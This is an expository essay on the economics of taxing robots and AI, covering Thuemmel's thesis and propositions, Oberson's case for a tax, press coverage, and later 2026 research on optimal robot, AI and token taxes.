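The three papers now disagree about timing. Nakatani (2022), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in the Automated Economy*, writes that Costinot and Werning's tax declines as automation advances, and that the tax of Rebelo and colleagues lasts only while routine workers remain in the labour force. Thuemmel's final version is the only one of the three in which the case for a tax begins when robots become cheap. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find a similar delay in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*. In their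 model, a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

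## Public views on taxing robots, jobs and artificial intelligence

By the time Thuemmel defended his thesis in 2019, politicians and economists had been arguing about a robot tax for several years. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, raised the idea in a draft report that Thuemmel dates to 2015, and reactions were mostly negative. According to CDBF, a centre for banking and financial law in Geneva, the Parliament considered the tax in a report of 16 February 2017 but decided against it. Bill Gates supported a robot tax the next day in an interview with the news site Quartz. In March, the economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller supported a temporary tax to help pay for the adjustment to automation.

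Gates argued that the state taxes a factory worker's pay, so it should tax a robot that takes over the work just as heavily. Nextens, a Dutch publisher for tax advisers, quoted him and Benoît Hamon, a French Socialist presidential candidate, in its coverage of Thuemmel's thesis. Hamon wanted companies to pay social contributions on all the value they add, not only on wages, because shareholders benefit when a machine replaces a worker.

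Suppose a worker costs a firm €40,000 a year, including €12,000 in tax, and a robot could do the same work for €35,000. The firm saves €5,000 by buying the robot, while the state loses €12,000. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, the state recovers the tax and the economy is €5,000 better off. If the worker never works again, the economy has spent €35,000 on a robot to free up time that, given take-home pay of €28,000, the worker valued at no more than that amount. A €12,000 tax on the robot would make the firm keep the worker in both cases, which is a good outcome only if the worker had no other job to go to.

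### The 2019 essay

Thuemmel responded to these proposals in "A Case for Taxing Robots?", his essay in the collection by Durán-Cabré and colleagues. He begins with the effect of robots on jobs, summarising research that is less pessimistic than public opinion was in 2017, when three quarters of Europeans expected robots and artificial intelligence (AI) to destroy more jobs than they created.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industrial robots in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots contributed to productivity growth and did not significantly reduce total employment, although the low-skilled share of employment fell. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but business services added enough jobs to offset the loss. Medium-skilled workers in routine jobs were the most likely to see their earnings fall relative to other people's.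 Of the three studies, only Acemoglu and Restrepo's, on the United States, found that total employment fell. Thuemmel concludes that robots moderately increased wage inequality and that their effect on total employment depends on whether other parts of the economy grow.

He then raises three practical objections to a robot tax. Any dividing line between robots and other machines would be somewhat arbitrary and would distort what firms buy. Firms might also do less research on automation, which would lower future productivity. And if one country introduced the tax alone, firms might move production abroad.

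Thuemmel does not think these objections rule out a tax, which could still be worthwhile if it greatly increased welfare. But he puts the gain at only about $20 per person a year, and therefore calls the case for the tax weak. (The essay pairs this gain with a tax of about 1%. In his 2018 working paper, a rate near 1% brought only about $9.)

Thuemmel writes in the essay that income taxes need to become more progressive because robots increase inequality. If that is not feasible, for example for political reasons, he says governments will have to reconsider the case for taxing robots.

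This condition matters because his estimate of the gain assumes an already optimal income tax. Where a government can't raise taxes on high incomes, more inequality remains for a robot tax to reduce. The robot tax in the first paper by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro was much higher when the income tax was less flexible, which fits this reasoning. In January 2019 Thuemmel told De Ingenieur that actual income taxes were not at all optimal. A suboptimal income tax alone does not meet his condition, because a government may still be able to reform it.

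The press coverage from that month was simpler. The Tinbergen Institute's notice of his defence had "Not recommended" in its headline and included no condition about politics. Nextens, relaying a report from the newspaper FD, contrasted robots with low-skilled workers. De Ingenieur likewise quoted Thuemmel as saying that robots mainly replace people on low incomes. That omits the manual workers, who earn the least in his model and lose from a robot tax.

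He also told De Ingenieur that breaking up overly large companies would do more good than taxing robots. This was a broader opinion, as none of the three studies in his thesis deals with market power. Daubanes and Yanni make a related argument in the Barcelona collection that if robots generate rents, meaning profits beyond those needed to attract investment, governments should tax those rents first.

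### Oberson's case for a tax

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, argues for a robot tax in the same collection. He had already done so in the Swiss newspaper Le Temps in October 2016, four months before Gates. He says nobody knows whether new jobs will replace the ones that AI destroys, but he doubts there will be enough. Agreeing on a tax would take a long time, as it has for digital companies, so he wants governments to start preparing now.

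Oberson writes that if many people lost their jobs, governments would collect less income tax and fewer social contributions just as they needed more money to support the unemployed. Consumption would also fall.

His proposal resembles a Swiss tax on homeowners, who pay income tax on the rent they would otherwise have paid. Similarly, a company would pay tax on the wages it would have paid people to do a robot's work. In the example above, the firm would owe tax on a €40,000 salary that nobody receives. A fixed charge per robot would be simpler. Later, states could make robots legal persons, as they did with corporations in the nineteenth century, and the robots themselves would then owe the tax.

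Oberson agrees with Thuemmel that robots are hard to define and that taxing them is an international problem. He would define them by how autonomously they work and how they affect human work. This definition includes software, so machines without a body would not escape the tax, but officials would have to judge how much human work each system replaces. Daubanes and Yanni point out that most jobs combine tasks that are easy to automate with others that are not, which makes this judgement difficult.

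Thuemmel and Oberson are mainly considering different futures. Oberson worries about mass unemployment, which Thuemmel's model does not include, so Thuemmel's estimate of $20 has little bearing on that situation. A later commentary published by CDBF extends the argument to AI, calling a tax on it worth considering if the pessimists turn out to be right.

### Thuemmel's propositions and his remarks on AI

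In the propositions submitted with his thesis, Thuemmel writes that automation is more likely in the near future to cause income inequality than to make large numbers of people leave the workforce. He prefers to call this withdrawal from work "technological non-participation" rather than technological unemployment. He thinks whether it becomes widespread depends crucially on how fast displaced workers can learn new tasks.

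Two further propositions are that labour market institutions are crucial to how automation affects work, and that AI might affect income inequality quite differently from automation. Each is a single sentence with no supporting argument. The list ends with Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

He expanded on the proposition about AI in his interview with De Ingenieur, saying that AI also affects the jobs of highly educated people and so could make incomes more equal. He argued that anyone who wants to tax robots to reduce inequality should, to be consistent, subsidise AI. He was not recommending such a subsidy, since he opposed the robot tax. There is no known later statement by him on AI.

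Growiec and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, without citing him. They assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to that of manual workers. Until cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs, the narrower pay gap makes redistribution easier, so the government should subsidise AI and tax conventional machines. After that point, it should tax AI and subsidise both conventional machines and manual work. A universal basic income would not change these results. They work out whether each tax should be positive or negative, but not the rates.

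The evidence for the assumption is limited. Growiec and colleagues write that AI seems to reduce wage inequality, citing a 2025 study by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini of AI innovation and labour's share of income in European regions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz expects AI to increase inequality and fears that firms will use it to cut labour out of production and concentrate profits at the top, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both could be right, since wages can become more equal while a larger share of income goes to company owners. Thuemmel's remark applies only to inequality between workers.

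### Later research on taxing robots and AI

In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, a paper from April 2026, Nakatani and Miyamoto found that the best long-run robot tax for the United States is zero. A preprint posted in July 2026 is almost certainly a revised version. It has the same title, the same basic model and much of the same wording, and it includes thanks to two referees and a journal's editors.

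The model has unskilled workers, skilled workers and the owners of capital. Robots and AI form a single kind of capital that replaces unskilled workers. After making this capital 50% more productive, Nakatani and Miyamoto change one tax at a time and give any extra revenue to unskilled workers. A low robot tax helps those workers, but it reduces investment, and everyone else loses more than the unskilled workers gain.

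In the July version, the best robot tax is still only 0.2% when productivity rises by 150%, and 1% when it rises by 200%. The preprint compares the 1% figure with Thuemmel's 2023 article, in which the tax is also at most 1%. The best rate also depends on how easily machines can replace unskilled workers. It approaches 10% when the elasticity of substitution is 20 instead of the baseline 1.9, which makes machines and unskilled workers almost interchangeable.

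The paper's result about robots changed less in the revision than the rest of its advice. In April, Nakatani and Miyamoto recommended cutting the consumption tax in the baseline case, but the July version raises it to an optimum of 66.8% of the price before tax. The preprint warns against reading this as a literal recommendation.

These results also bear on Thuemmel's condition, because Nakatani and Miyamoto test the robot tax with income taxes at their actual level, not an ideal one, and still find no case for it. However, their welfare measure weighs a 1% gain for a rich person and a 1% gain for a poor person equally. A government that cares more about the poor could still favour a small robot tax.

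Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, come closer to supporting the condition. They study policies that steer innovation towards technology that benefits workers, with robot taxes as one application, and find that steering is more valuable where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering first rises and then falls. They conclude that once it starts to fall, the government should rely more on redistribution.

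Thuemmel's call for more progressive income taxes also has support. According to Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Kleven and Zidar (2026) show that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour. Spencer Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, warned that taxes can become too progressive and weaken work incentives and growth. Thuemmel's models already include the effect on work incentives, so the warning concerns how progressive taxes should be rather than whether to make them more progressive.

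*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to tax robots that is missing from Thuemmel's work. In its model, firms automate too much because each ignores some of the harm it does to others. A tax on profits doesn't help. If a firm earns €100 with workers and €110 with robots, a 20% profit tax leaves it with €80 or €88, so it still chooses robots. A €15 charge for using robots would lead it to choose workers. If this harm is large, a robot tax could be worth more than Thuemmel's estimates suggest.

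Lost revenue, which concerned Gates, is a separate problem. Daubanes and Yanni argued in 2019 that robots should increase tax revenue, because higher output raises total pay. They assumed that workers' share of income stays the same. Bastani and colleagues instead allow that share to fall. They note that Thuemmel's 2023 article takes the government's need for revenue as given.

In their model of the European Union, automation shifts income from labour to capital, which most member states tax less. Revenue rises, but more slowly than the economy. If public services such as health care grow in line with demand, the budget deficit increases by almost 1% of total value added while output grows by 12%. If services stay at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. Gates therefore had a point about revenue, but the effect on the deficit depends heavily on public spending. Bastani and colleagues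 do not study which taxes would be best.

A more progressive income tax would also be of little use if hardly any wages were left to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. They would rely first on consumption taxes, because a robot tax would discourage investment. They consider taxes on robots and computing power appropriate only later, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and keep a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

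Thuemmel's objection about definitions has led to other proposals. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and rates it as easy to audit and less risky for innovation than other robot taxes. Another option is to change existing tax rules. South Korea's policy on a tax credit for investment in automation is known as the first robot tax, and an evaluation cited by *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests it may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

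Tokens are easier to count than robots are to define, but a token tax still requires a decision about who should pay. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens used by consumers, but not those used by firms in production, as long as people remain the main consumers. Such a tax raises money without distorting production, but it would not discourage firms from replacing workers. The robot tax in Thuemmel's model narrows wage gaps by discouraging that replacement.
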